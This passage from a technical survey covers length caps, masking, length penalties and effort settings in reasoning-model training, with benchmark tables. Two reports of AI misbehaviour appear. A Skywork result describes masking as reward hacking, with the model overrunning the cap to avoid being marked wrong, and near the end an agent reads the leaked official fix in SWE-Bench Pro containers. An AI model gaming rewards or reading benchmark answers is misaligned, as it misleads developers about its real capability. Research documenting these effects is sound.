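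*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) measured this saving on DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. One run had a cap of about 16,000 tokens throughout, while the other started at 8,000 and switched to 16,000 at step 540. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, and the second took roughly 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps. In training a related model, the 8,000-token stage cut the average AIME 2024 response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with similar accuracy when the test allowed 32,000. Accuracy and length both rose again under a higher cap, so the model could still learn to use longer reasoning after the tight stage.

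*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes a similar schedule, with caps rising from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell early in the first stage and recovered only to nearly its starting level, but skipping that stage gave a worse final model. The developers suspect that the model learns to write more compactly in the first stage, which helps when the cap is raised.

### Four attempts under a cap

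The table shows how the same four attempts score under a plain cap at 8,000 tokens, the same cap with masking, and a ramp between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens. Each cell gives the reward, then the GRPO advantage.

| Attempt | Plain cap | Cap with masking | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1, +1.00 | 1, 0.00 | 1.0, +0.70 |
| Right, 6,000 tokens | 1, +1.00 | 1, 0.00 | 1.0, +0.70 |
| Right, 10,000 tokens | 0, −1.00 | left out | 0.5, +0.30 |
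| Wrong, 12,000 tokens | 0, −1.00 | left out | −2.0, −1.71 |

The plain cap treats the first two attempts alike, although one is three times as long as the other. It also counts the correct 10,000-token answer as a failure. Supporters can accept this if the model can solve the problem in under 8,000 tokens, as it did in two attempts here. This is much harder to defend when a problem requires 10,000 tokens.

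Masking removes that unfair punishment, but in this group it leaves two equal rewards and nothing to learn. (In another version of masking, the trainer includes the cut-off attempts when it calculates the mean and standard deviation, and only then sets their advantages to zero. The two short answers would then keep their +1.)

The ramp comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, the paper behind the GRPO variant that Chang and colleagues used. It adds a length term to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one:

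$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le L_{\text{soft}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{L_{\text{soft}} - L}{L_{\text{hard}} - L_{\text{soft}}} & L_{\text{soft}} < L \le L_{\text{hard}} \\[4pt] -1 & L > L_{\text{hard}} \end{cases}$$

In the table, the soft limit is 8,000 tokens and the hard limit is 12,000, so the third attempt loses half a point but still earns a positive advantage. A right answer that finishes always scores between 0 and 1, and a wrong one between −2 and −1. This is in effect a steep length penalty over a short range before a cap. But the software has to keep generating up to 12,000 tokens, which reduces the saving in training time.

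Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with no prior reasoning training, using a soft limit of 16,384 tokens and a hard limit of 20,480. They added their techniques one at a time. Plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, and masking truncated attempts raised that to 36%. A looser limit on increases in token probability raised it to 38%, a penalty that grows between the two length limits to 41%, equal weight for every token to 42%, and skipping groups whose attempts all succeeded or all failed to 50%.

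Masking and the ramp account for nine of the 20 points, although each gain depends on which changes had already been made. The aim was to improve accuracy, and responses generally grew longer during training. The ablation is therefore good evidence that crudely punishing cut-off attempts can hurt accuracy, even with a generous cap, but it provides little evidence about saving tokens.

### How hard to punish an overrun

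For controlling cost, masking has an awkward side effect. The Skywork report writes the average training reward on a problem as a product:

$$J = p_{\text{finish}} \times a_{\text{finish}}$$

Here $p_{\text{finish}}$ is the chance that an attempt ends within the cap, and $a_{\text{finish}}$ is the accuracy of the attempts that do. Without masking, the model can improve by raising either. In the 8,000-token stage, about 40% of attempts hit the cap at first. Reward rose over the first 100 steps mainly because fewer attempts overran. Accuracy among the finished attempts fell sharply during those steps and began to climb only later.

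When the Skywork team masked cut-off attempts, leaving them out of training, $a_{\text{finish}}$ rose as they had hoped. But more and more attempts ran past the limit, and overall training accuracy fell. The team calls this a form of reward hacking, because a model that runs past the limit on a hard problem avoids being marked wrong. With 32,000 tokens available at test time, the models trained with and without masking were equally accurate, but the one trained without it used fewer tokens, so the team dropped masking.

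Masking does better in some other experiments. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports clear benefits from masking under an 8,000-token cap, but little benefit at 20,000, where the masked models also wrote longer responses. The AceReason-Nemotron developers got better results without masking in their final, 32,000-token stage. The effect on accuracy seems to depend on the model and the cap. For saving tokens, the case against masking is fairly strong, because masking removes most of the training incentive to finish within the cap.

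Punishing an overrun more than a wrong answer can reinforce wrong answers. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave overlong attempts a reward of −1 and wrong ones 0, because about 10% of their model's responses were abnormally long and repetitive. Suppose one attempt is wrong after 3,000 tokens and three others overrun. The wrong answer has the best reward in the group and gets an advantage of +1.73, so training would reinforce it. Tan and colleagues prevent this by limiting the advantage of any wrong answer to zero or below and keeping that of any right answer positive. The ramp can also reinforce wrong answers, but a plain cap can't, because it gives wrong answers and overruns the same minimum reward.

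All of this assumes that a cut-off attempt has produced nothing worth checking. That is true when a maths attempt is cut off before it reaches an answer, but an agent may already have done work that can be checked. *FrogNano* (2026) used no masking and no ramp, and its 4-billion-parameter coding agent earned half the reward during training if it had solved the task when it hit a limit.

### Repairing GRPO for a tight cap

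Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained DeepSeek's distilled 7B model on 40,000 competition maths problems, with 512 problems per batch and 16 attempts per problem. Under plain GRPO with a 4,000-token cap, responses became shorter, but accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling.

They traced part of the loss to the variance of the advantages. Before any training, they scored the model's attempts under four caps. The average variance within a problem was 0.29 at 16,000 tokens, 0.30 at 12,000, 0.32 at 8,000 and 0.40 at 4,000. GRPO's formula gives a group of attempts a variance of 1 if their results are mixed and 0 if they are all the same, so these figures are probably the share of problems with mixed results. A tighter cap produces mixed results in some groups that used to be entirely right, because some of their attempts no longer finish within the cap.

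Some of that extra variance is useful, because without it a cap could not train the model to be brief. But it is also noisy, since two equally good attempts can fall on opposite sides of the limit. GRPO then magnifies the noise by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 15 of 16 attempts succeed and one runs slightly over the limit, that one gets an advantage of −3.87, compared with −1 for each failure in a group where half the attempts fail.

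The repair is to subtract the group's mean as before but divide by a standard deviation calculated over the whole batch:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}}$$

The lone overrun now counts 1.9 times as much as a failure in the evenly split group, instead of 3.9 times. With this change, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended roughly three points above plain GRPO at a similar length. (*DLER* also contains a proof that more variance means more bias. Its last step treats the average of one over the standard deviation as rising with the variance, when it falls, so the training runs are the better evidence.)

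Accuracy was still below the original model's, and the model's outputs were becoming less varied. GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of a token, typically to 20% either way, and ignores any token already past the limit in the direction of the change. As Yu and colleagues point out, the upper limit has no practical effect on a token with a probability of 0.9, but it stops one with a probability of 0.01 from rising above 0.012.

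In the capped runs, the limits affected only about 1% of tokens. Many of these were words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "thus", which tend to open a new line of reasoning. Liu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28% and kept the lower one at 20%. Output variety then dipped and rose again instead of collapsing. This repair is somewhat at odds with keeping traces short, because traces with more of these words are usually longer. Presumably it works because the cap still restricts how much the model can explore.

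The remaining difficulty was a shortage of useful problems. Early in training, all 16 attempts earned no reward on nearly half the problems, mostly because they all hit the cap. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40% of problems. Responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the cap.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model overfitting to easy problems, which dominated the batch. That explanation is incomplete, because a group with equal rewards barely affects the update. More likely, each update relied on too few problems, mostly ones the model could already solve in few tokens. Their fix, also from *DAPO*, discards equal-reward groups and samples new problems until the batch is full. With this change, length dropped quickly and then rose towards the cap as the model became able to solve harder problems. A problem that the model never solves within 4,000 tokens still contributes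 nothing to the update.

### What the repaired cap achieved

The table compares the original 7B model with DLER after 450 training steps and with a difficulty-aware version trained for 150 more steps. The tests allowed about 32,000 tokens. Each cell gives accuracy and average token count.

| Benchmark | Original | DLER | Difficulty-aware DLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6%, 3,999 | 94.2%, 1,634 | 94.2%, 1,481 |
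| AIME 2024 | 55.4%, 13,241 | 55.6%, 3,230 | 53.9%, 2,878 |
| AMC | 82.9%, 7,461 | 84.4%, 2,512 | 84.6%, 2,286 |
| Minerva | 49.8%, 5,199 | 53.9%, 2,058 | 53.6%, 1,896 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.2%, 8,837 | 60.5%, 2,592 | 61.2%, 2,296 |
| Average length | 7,747 | 2,405 | 2,167 |

DLER used 69% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was at least as high on every test set. The 1.5B version used 77% fewer tokens (2,466, down from 10,499), and its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4%.

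DLER also cut a larger share of tokens on harder problems, 76% on AIME compared with 59% on MATH, while Arora and Zanette's length penalty cut a larger share on easier ones. This is as one would expect, because a fixed cap rejects a 10,000-token answer but doesn't affect a 2,000-token one.

An independent test of the released DLER 7B model gave less favorable results. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.6% accuracy on AIME 2024, against 55.1% for the original model, and 33.6% against 39.9% on AIME 2025. On the easier MATH-500 and AMC sets, DLER was level or slightly ahead. The two tests clearly disagree, even though both teams averaged over many attempts per problem. The tight cap probably lowered accuracy by several points on the hardest problems without lowering it on the rest.

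The difficulty-aware version lowers the cap from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 on easy problems, meaning those the model solves in at least half of its attempts. This saved another 10% of tokens for the 7B model and 15% for the 1.5B one. The 7B model's AIME accuracy fell by 1.7 points, which could be chance, since the AceReason-Nemotron paper reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points for AIME 2024 scores averaged over 16 attempts. The method also loses some of the simplicity that makes a cap attractive, because someone has to choose two limits and a threshold.

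A stronger model was harder to shorten without losing accuracy. When Liu and colleagues applied the recipe to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B with a looser cap of 6,000 tokens, average length fell from 5,996 tokens to 2,735, but accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024 and by 0.4 points on MATH. They attribute the drop to the public training problems, which may be too easy for a model whose developers had better private data.

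Merging weights recovered the lost accuracy. The merge kept the largest 25% of the changes that training had made to the model's weights, scaled them by 0.7 and added them to the original weights. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME and 95.2% on MATH, using 3,237 tokens on average. Merging is convenient because it needs no further training, but it also partly undoes the training, and AIME responses grew from 3,867 tokens to 5,013. A looser cap might have given the same result.

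### The same cap with a simpler update

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, keep the reward of 1 for a correct answer within the cap and strip down almost everything else. They drop the term that holds the model close to its starting point, the division by the standard deviation and even the subtraction of the mean. What remains is ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, restricted to those that are correct and short enough:

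$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\,:\,c_i = 1,\; L_i \le \tau} \frac{1}{L_{\max}} \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \log \pi(o_{i,t})$$

Here $\tau$ is the cap, $\pi(o_{i,t})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $t$ of attempt $i$, and $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest response in the batch. In the four-attempt example, the 2,000- and 6,000-token answers get the same positive push, and the other two attempts get none. The long correct answer becomes less likely only because the shorter ones become more likely.

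This resembles masking, but the model still learns from the two short answers even though their rewards are equal. It also differs less from GRPO than it appears to, because subtracting a group's mean mostly reduces noise and, apart from a constant factor, leaves the average update unchanged. The important change is probably that it no longer divides by the standard deviation, a step DLER also removed at the group level.

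With a cap of 3,500 tokens, the 7B model's average length over five maths sets fell from 8,199 tokens to 2,454, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%. The 1.5B model's average length fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 59.0% to 59.9%. The best comparison is with ThinkPrune, which uses the same kind of reward with GRPO and, according to *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), adjusts the cap over three stages. ThinkPrune's 7B model was less accurate, at 69.7%, and used more tokens, at 4,188. This supports the argument in *DLER* that the update rule matters a great deal when the reward is a cap.

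For the 1.5B model, the simpler method also used about half as much time and memory per step as ThinkPrune, and response length settled after about 300 steps instead of 500. Zhao and colleagues put the total time at about 30% of ThinkPrune's.

Their 7B model was trained with a 3,500-token cap but averaged 4,039 tokens on AIME 2025, where it scored 40.0%, compared with 38.6% before training. So a model trained with a cap can still write more when a problem seems to need it, which means the cap can't guarantee a maximum cost in use.

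The method is simple, but it can fail. When Zhao and colleagues divided each attempt's contribution by its own length instead of $L_{\max}$, length and accuracy both fell almost to zero after about 250 steps. Training on a fixed batch of the model's short answers, whether done once or repeated a few times, also worked much less well than drawing new answers at every step. The choice of cap mattered less. A limit of 3,000 tokens slightly reduced accuracy, and 4,000 did no better than 3,500 but took longer to train.

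### Cutting only the outliers

Wu and colleagues use a cap much more selectively. They noticed that during ordinary reinforcement learning, responses grow longer even on problems the model could already solve every time. Those problems produce no advantages, so the growth must come from elsewhere. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both easy and hard problems, which suggests that the model learns to hesitate on hard problems and carries the habit to easy ones.

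Their method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, acts only when every attempt at a problem is right. It calculates a cutoff from the lengths in that group:

$$T = \text{mean}(L) + 3 \times \text{std}(L)$$

The trainer shortens any attempt that exceeds $T$ by at least 32 tokens and scores it again. An attempt that loses its final answer this way counts as wrong. Suppose all 32 attempts in a group are correct, but 31 take 1,000 tokens each and one takes 5,000. Without the cutoff, they would all get the same score, and the group would provide no training signal. With the cutoff, which is about 3,213 tokens here, the long attempt loses its answer and gets an advantage of −5.57, while the others get +0.18, so training discourages the long attempt.

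The rule would not affect the four-attempt example, because one of its attempts is wrong. It could not affect any group of four, since an attempt can be more than three standard deviations above the mean only in a group of at least 11. Wu and colleagues used groups of 32.

The rule affected fewer than 0.5% of attempts but shortened responses generally. Training also used an ordinary cap of 8,000 tokens, or 4,000 in a stricter version. The table gives AIME 2024 accuracy and average token counts for three of DeepSeek's distilled models.

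| Model | Original | 4,000-token cap | 8,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0%, 15,498 | 43.1%, 3,342 | 52.2%, 5,151 |
| 7B | 55.1%, 13,088 | 54.8%, 2,958 | 62.6%, 4,903 |
| 32B | 72.4%, 10,299 | 65.3%, 2,622 | 73.2%, 4,151 |

Most of the 1.5B model's gain came from long training under an ordinary cap, along with measures to keep the outputs varied and the batches full. Without the rule for cutting outliers, the same training under an 8,000-token cap reached 51.5% using 6,879 tokens, which removed more than half the tokens and added over 20 points. Cutting outliers then saved another quarter of the tokens on AIME and about a third on AMC, with little change in accuracy.

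Even a cap that affects very few attempts can do damage if it cuts off the wrong ones. Applying the rule to every group, rather than only the fully solved ones, lowered AIME accuracy to 47.8%. Setting the cutoff at one or two standard deviations instead of three made training collapse.

The ordinary cap had to be set just as carefully. Lowering it from 8,000 tokens to 4,000 cut the 1.5B model's training time from about seven and a half days to five and a half, but it also lowered every model's accuracy on AIME. The 32B model scored slightly above the original with the 8,000-token cap but lost seven points with the 4,000-token cap. On MATH-500, the 32B model with the 4,000-token cap scored 94.5%, about the same as the original, while using 861 tokens instead of 3,557. Although a cap is a single setting, the right value depends on the model and on the hardest problems it has to solve.

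## The case for limits when the model runs, and for models trained to expect them

A penalty or cap in training fixes one trade-off between accuracy and cost for everyone who later uses the model, but users want different trade-offs. If a right answer is worth $v$ to a user and each token costs $c$, another $\Delta L$ tokens are worth buying when

$$v\,\Delta p > c\,\Delta L$$

This is the rule for a flat length penalty with $\lambda = c/v$. At a price of 10 dollars per million output tokens, a 2,000-token recheck costs two cents. If a user values a right answer at 20 cents, the recheck has to raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which matches the earlier examples' penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. If the user values it at 20 dollars, a gain of 0.1 percentage points is enough, and the same penalty is 100 times too high. The trainer can't know $v$, so supporters of run-time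 limits leave the decision to the user.

A run-time cap also guarantees a maximum, and it works on models the user cannot retrain. The argument's weakness is that users may know what an answer is worth without knowing how much reasoning the problem needs.

### What the user gets at the limit

An ordinary cap stops the output. OpenAI warns developers that a response can reach its limit before any visible text appears, in which case they pay for the input and the reasoning but receive no answer. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output until developers learn how much their prompts need.

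The software can instead end the reasoning at the limit and make the model answer at once from the partial trace, a technique the 2025 paper *s1* calls budget forcing. The same technique can lengthen a trace by adding the word "Wait" when the model tries to stop. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) object in *L1* that cutting a trace off often interrupts the reasoning mid-step, which lowers accuracy.

The model may also finish in time on its own if its prompt includes the limit and it has been trained to plan for one. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, it could then write a complete short solution instead of the first 2,000 tokens of a long one.

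### The Coupling Tax

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, split accuracy under a run-time cap into two parts:

$$\text{accuracy} = p_{\text{finish}}\,a_{\text{finish}} + (1 - p_{\text{finish}})\,a_{\text{cut}}$$

The first two terms are the same as in the Skywork report's formula, and $a_{\text{cut}}$ is the accuracy of the responses that the software cuts off.

Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace, on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. With thinking on and a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the unfinished responses, 31.8% were right, so overall accuracy was 56.9%. If half the responses had finished, with the same accuracy in each group, overall accuracy would have been about 65%.

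The 31.8% depends on a generous scoring rule. When a response had no final answer, the scoring program used a marked result if it found one, and otherwise the last number in the text. If cut-off responses were counted as wrong, overall accuracy would be 37%. The 99.0% should also be interpreted cautiously, because the problems the model finishes within 512 tokens are mostly easy. A looser cap would let more responses finish, but accuracy among finished responses would probably be lower.

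With thinking off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same cap, using 152 tokens on average instead of 460. By the formula, the model would have had to finish thinking about 91% of the time to match that score. Thinking caught up at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens on average, compared with 153 for direct answers. On the harder MATH-500 problems, direct answers were still ahead at 2,048 tokens, by 68.4% to 54.8%, but thinking reached 71.0% at 4,096. So under a tight cap, turning thinking off can be better than cutting it short, although the tight cap also rules out any gain from longer reasoning.

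Nie and colleagues also report that the loss grows with model size, but the longer traces of the newer Qwen3.5 generation seem a better explanation. At 512 tokens, thinking trailed direct answers by 36 points in the 8B Qwen3 and by 77 points in a 27B Qwen3.5, which finished only 0.7% of its traces. In a 9B Qwen3.5, close in size to the Qwen3 model, thinking trailed by 78 points.

Some of the loss comes from making the trace and the answer share one limit. The trace comes first, so if it reaches the limit, there is no room for the answer, even when the trace already contains most of the solution. Separate limits avoid this. Nie and colleagues' method first has the model answer directly, and accepts the answer if it finishes within a cap. Otherwise the model reasons up to a second cap. If the software cuts the trace off, a separate pass with thinking off reads the partial trace and writes the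 answer.

On MATH-500, giving the answer its own token allowance raised this procedure's score by 12.2 points when the reasoning cap was 2,048 tokens, and by 2.2 points when it was 4,096. The gain was smaller at the larger cap because fewer traces were cut off, 55% instead of 91%. With the larger cap, the method scored 74.0%, three points above ordinary thinking. It was less useful on GSM8K, where a version with several rounds of refinement scored 90.9% using 288 tokens. Turning thinking off and capping the output at 512 tokens scored higher and used fewer tokens.

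### Training on partial traces

Forced answers are often poor because the model has mostly learned to answer after a complete trace. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, train it to answer after an incomplete one. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, writes a full trace and an answer. A second copy, the student, receives only the start of that trace, cut at a random point anywhere from 0% to 100% of its length. Training adjusts the student so that the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens match the teacher's:

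$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x, r)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x, \bar r)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $r$ the full trace, $\bar r$ the partial one and $y$ the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The loss is computed only on the answer, so nothing directly rewards the student for a short trace. The method needs no answer key, because the teacher's answer is the target even when it is wrong.

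The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B before and after this training. The training and test problems in each column came from the same dataset. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, and Dolci is a much harder set of maths problems. When the model reached the reasoning limit, the software made it answer within 200 more tokens.

| Reasoning limit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
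| 128 tokens | 26.3% → 63.5% | 21.2% → 25.8% | 26.0% → 35.1% | 9.3% → 11.8% |
| 512 tokens | 83.2% → 92.1% | 45.4% → 58.0% | 60.3% → 63.2% | 11.5% → 15.5% |
| 2,048 tokens | 93.6% → 93.8% | 80.8% → 85.6% | 76.6% → 78.3% | 17.2% → 19.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 94.5% → 93.6% | 91.4% → 91.2% | 84.9% → 81.3% | 34.2% → 24.2% |

Forcing an answer seems to help a lot even without the training. With a 512-token limit on GSM8K, the untrained 4B model scored 83.2%, while the larger 8B model in Nie and colleagues' test scored 56.9% when its output was cut off. Some of that difference comes from the 200 extra tokens, which are enough to finish an easy calculation.

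The training helped most where the limit was tight and the problems were fairly easy. The ten-point loss on Dolci at 8,192 tokens is serious. One likely reason is that the teacher was wrong on about two-thirds of those problems, so the student mostly learned to reach wrong answers sooner. When Silvestri and Cetin trained the model on GSM8K instead, its Dolci score at that limit rose to 39.3%, but its MATH-500 score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. The method is a reasonable choice if most traces will be cut off, but it is risky as protection against only the occasional overrun.

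### Putting the length in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 models receive the target before they start. Each training prompt ends with an instruction to think for $n$ tokens, with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. If the response has $L$ tokens and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the exact version is

$$r = c - \alpha\,\lvert n - L \rvert$$

with $\alpha = 0.0003$. A second version, L1-Max, treats $n$ as an upper limit:

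$$r = c \cdot \text{clip}\bigl(\alpha(n - L) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\bigr)$$

The clip function replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The table gives the rewards for a target of 2,000 tokens, using the same $\alpha$ for both versions.

| Attempt | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 500 tokens | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 |
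| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.30 | 0.00 |

L1-Exact rewards padding, because a model that solves the problem in 500 tokens earns more by writing another 1,500. L1-Max removes that incentive, but it isn't a hard limit. A right answer 1,000 tokens over the limit still earns more than a wrong one within it, and a right answer exactly at the limit earns only half the reward. In effect, L1-Max is a length penalty centred on a number the user chooses. Aggarwal and Welleck deliberately made the penalty gradual so that small overruns would still be penalised less than large ones during training.

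L1-Exact is DeepScaleR, the 1.5B model from the SAGE experiments, trained for 700 steps on the exact reward. Another 120 steps of training produced L1-Max. On maths problems, the average length of L1-Exact's responses was within about 3% of the target, but responses that were too long and too short partly cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, and another 500 steps of training reduced it to 10%. Outside maths, the model followed length instructions less closely, with average errors of 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. The same extra training roughly halved both. A user can therefore rely on L1 to control average cost on familiar tasks, but would still need a run-time cap to limit any single response.

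At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than budget forcing applied to the original DeepScaleR. This is good evidence for telling the model its limit in advance, though some of the gap may come from L1's extra training on short responses rather than from planning.

The fairest baseline is DeepScaleR trained further in the same 4,000-token window but with no target in the prompt. On average, L1-Exact scored about one point lower than this baseline and L1-Max about the same. The gap was larger on AIME 2024, where the baseline scored 32.1%, L1-Exact 24.8% and L1-Max 27.3%. The original DeepScaleR scored 40.2%, so the short training window lowered accuracy on hard problems and the targets lowered it further.

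A short token target can remove a model's checking of its work, as one of Aggarwal and Welleck's examples shows. The task was to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. With a target of 512 tokens, the model used a sound method, but in the last step it added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600, and gave a final answer of 625.6. With a target of 3,600 tokens, it did the sum correctly, checked the square root and answered 540. Words associated with checking were about twice as frequent in its long responses as in its short ones.

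At least one large developer, the Korean company Naver, has adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with both L1 rewards, using limits between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. Naver trained the model with the exact reward for about 300 steps, then with the maximum version for about 100 steps to shorten responses where possible.

### Effort settings

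Most commercial models now offer named effort levels instead of a token target. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", although some models accept only part of the range. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from "low" to "max", with "high" as the default for most models and "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Some earlier models took a token budget instead. For example, Docker, whose tools connect to several providers, lists token budgets for Google's Gemini 2.5 and named levels for Gemini 3.

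Anthropic's effort setting affects every output token, including those in tool calls, and not just the reasoning trace. According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, it also changes how many files Anthropic's coding agent reads, how much the agent verifies and how far it goes before checking with the user.

What developers have published about training for effort mostly concerns open-weight models. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, summarise five methods:

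- Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a continuous effort value and a cost per token, which is close to a flat length penalty at a rate the user can choose.
- DeepSeek trained several specialist models for V4 with different length penalties and context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once), and then distilled them into one model.
- Moonshot AI penalised Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget that depended on the problem. In agent tasks the budget included tool-call arguments.
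- OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in the system prompt.
- Qwen3 relies on a run-time cap, with software that interrupts the reasoning at the chosen budget.

The same word therefore refers to a length penalty in one model and a cap in another, and "medium" in one model is a poor guide to "medium" in another.

Like a length penalty, an effort setting learned in training can't guarantee a maximum. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Its interface enforces a separate limit, `max_tokens`, on the thinking and the answer together, so the problem Nie and colleagues describe applies here too. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* notes that responses are more likely to hit this limit at high effort. It advises raising the limit if the cut-off responses needed their reasoning, and lowering the effort if they didn't.

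For an agent, `max_tokens` applies to each request, not the whole task. Anthropic's *Task budgets* therefore describes an advisory token countdown for the whole run, and Avilla's *Budgets* (2026) describes an enforced spending cap.

High effort and a fixed limit can also conflict unintentionally, because longer reasoning fills the context window sooner. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business data, all 65 runs that filled the window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models. The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every step up in effort, and the step from high to extra-high added 1.9 to 11.5 points.

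### What higher effort buys

Sun and colleagues tested eight models at several effort levels, keeping the tasks and prompts the same. The table compares each model's lowest reasoning setting with the highest they tried. AIME 2026 scores are averages over ten attempts at each of 30 problems. The other two benchmarks test agents, with one run per task on 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench and 44 software issues from SWE-Bench Pro.

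| Model | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 49.4% → 70.8% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.7% → 97.0% | 65.2% → 74.2% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 76.4% → 82.0% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3% → 97.3% | 57.3% → 75.3% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 86.3% → 90.7% | 71.9% → 71.9% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
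| Inkling | 77.7% → 94.3% | 31.5% → 37.1% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7% | 77.5% → 73.0% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3% → 95.3% | 56.2% → 69.7% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

More effort usually helped, especially in maths, but models sometimes failed tasks at a higher setting that they had solved at a lower one. Total scores don't show these losses. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it gained five tasks and lost eight. All eight models lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between their lowest and highest settings.

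Luck could explain many of these losses. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one 16% of the time, and GPT-5.6-sol's eight losses are only 9% of the tasks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the role of luck, and checked their result against published data from another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, with four runs per task at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run solved it at the lower setting and all four failed at the higher one. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 of the 113 tasks and gained seven between high and extra-high.

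Even under this stricter test, chance alone can make many tasks appear lost. A task that a model solves 10% of the time at both settings would count as lost in 23% of comparisons. Sun and colleagues say the rate of reversals is about what chance would produce. The study therefore shows that paying for more effort doesn't guarantee solving every task that a cheaper run solved, but it doesn't show that extra reasoning made those tasks harder.

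Other tests suggest that the benefit depends on the model. In *CaveBench* (2026), a set of 200 questions on physical reasoning from images, high effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests scientific judgement, found that the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply but used many tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse did not improve.

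Sun and colleagues' evidence on cost is stronger. They looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, where extra effort could not have improved the result. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on the original SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high, partly because the agent made 28.4 model calls instead of 14.7. On DeepSWE, each step up in effort raised the cost of such tasks for all five models tested.

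Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much. An agent that reasons less on each turn may need more turns.

The original SWE-Bench Pro also overstated the benefit of high effort. Its containers included the project's version history, which could reveal the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. With the history removed and internet access restricted, as in the table, it scored 59.1% at both settings.

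If neither a low nor a high setting suits every task, the setting has to vary by task. Sun and colleagues asked the models to pick a level from the task description, but this was not consistently better than picking at random. Running each task at the lowest level, checking the result, and rerunning only the failures at the highest level worked better. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17%, compared with always using extra-high. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it raised the cost by 88% because the failed runs at the lowest level added a lot of expense.

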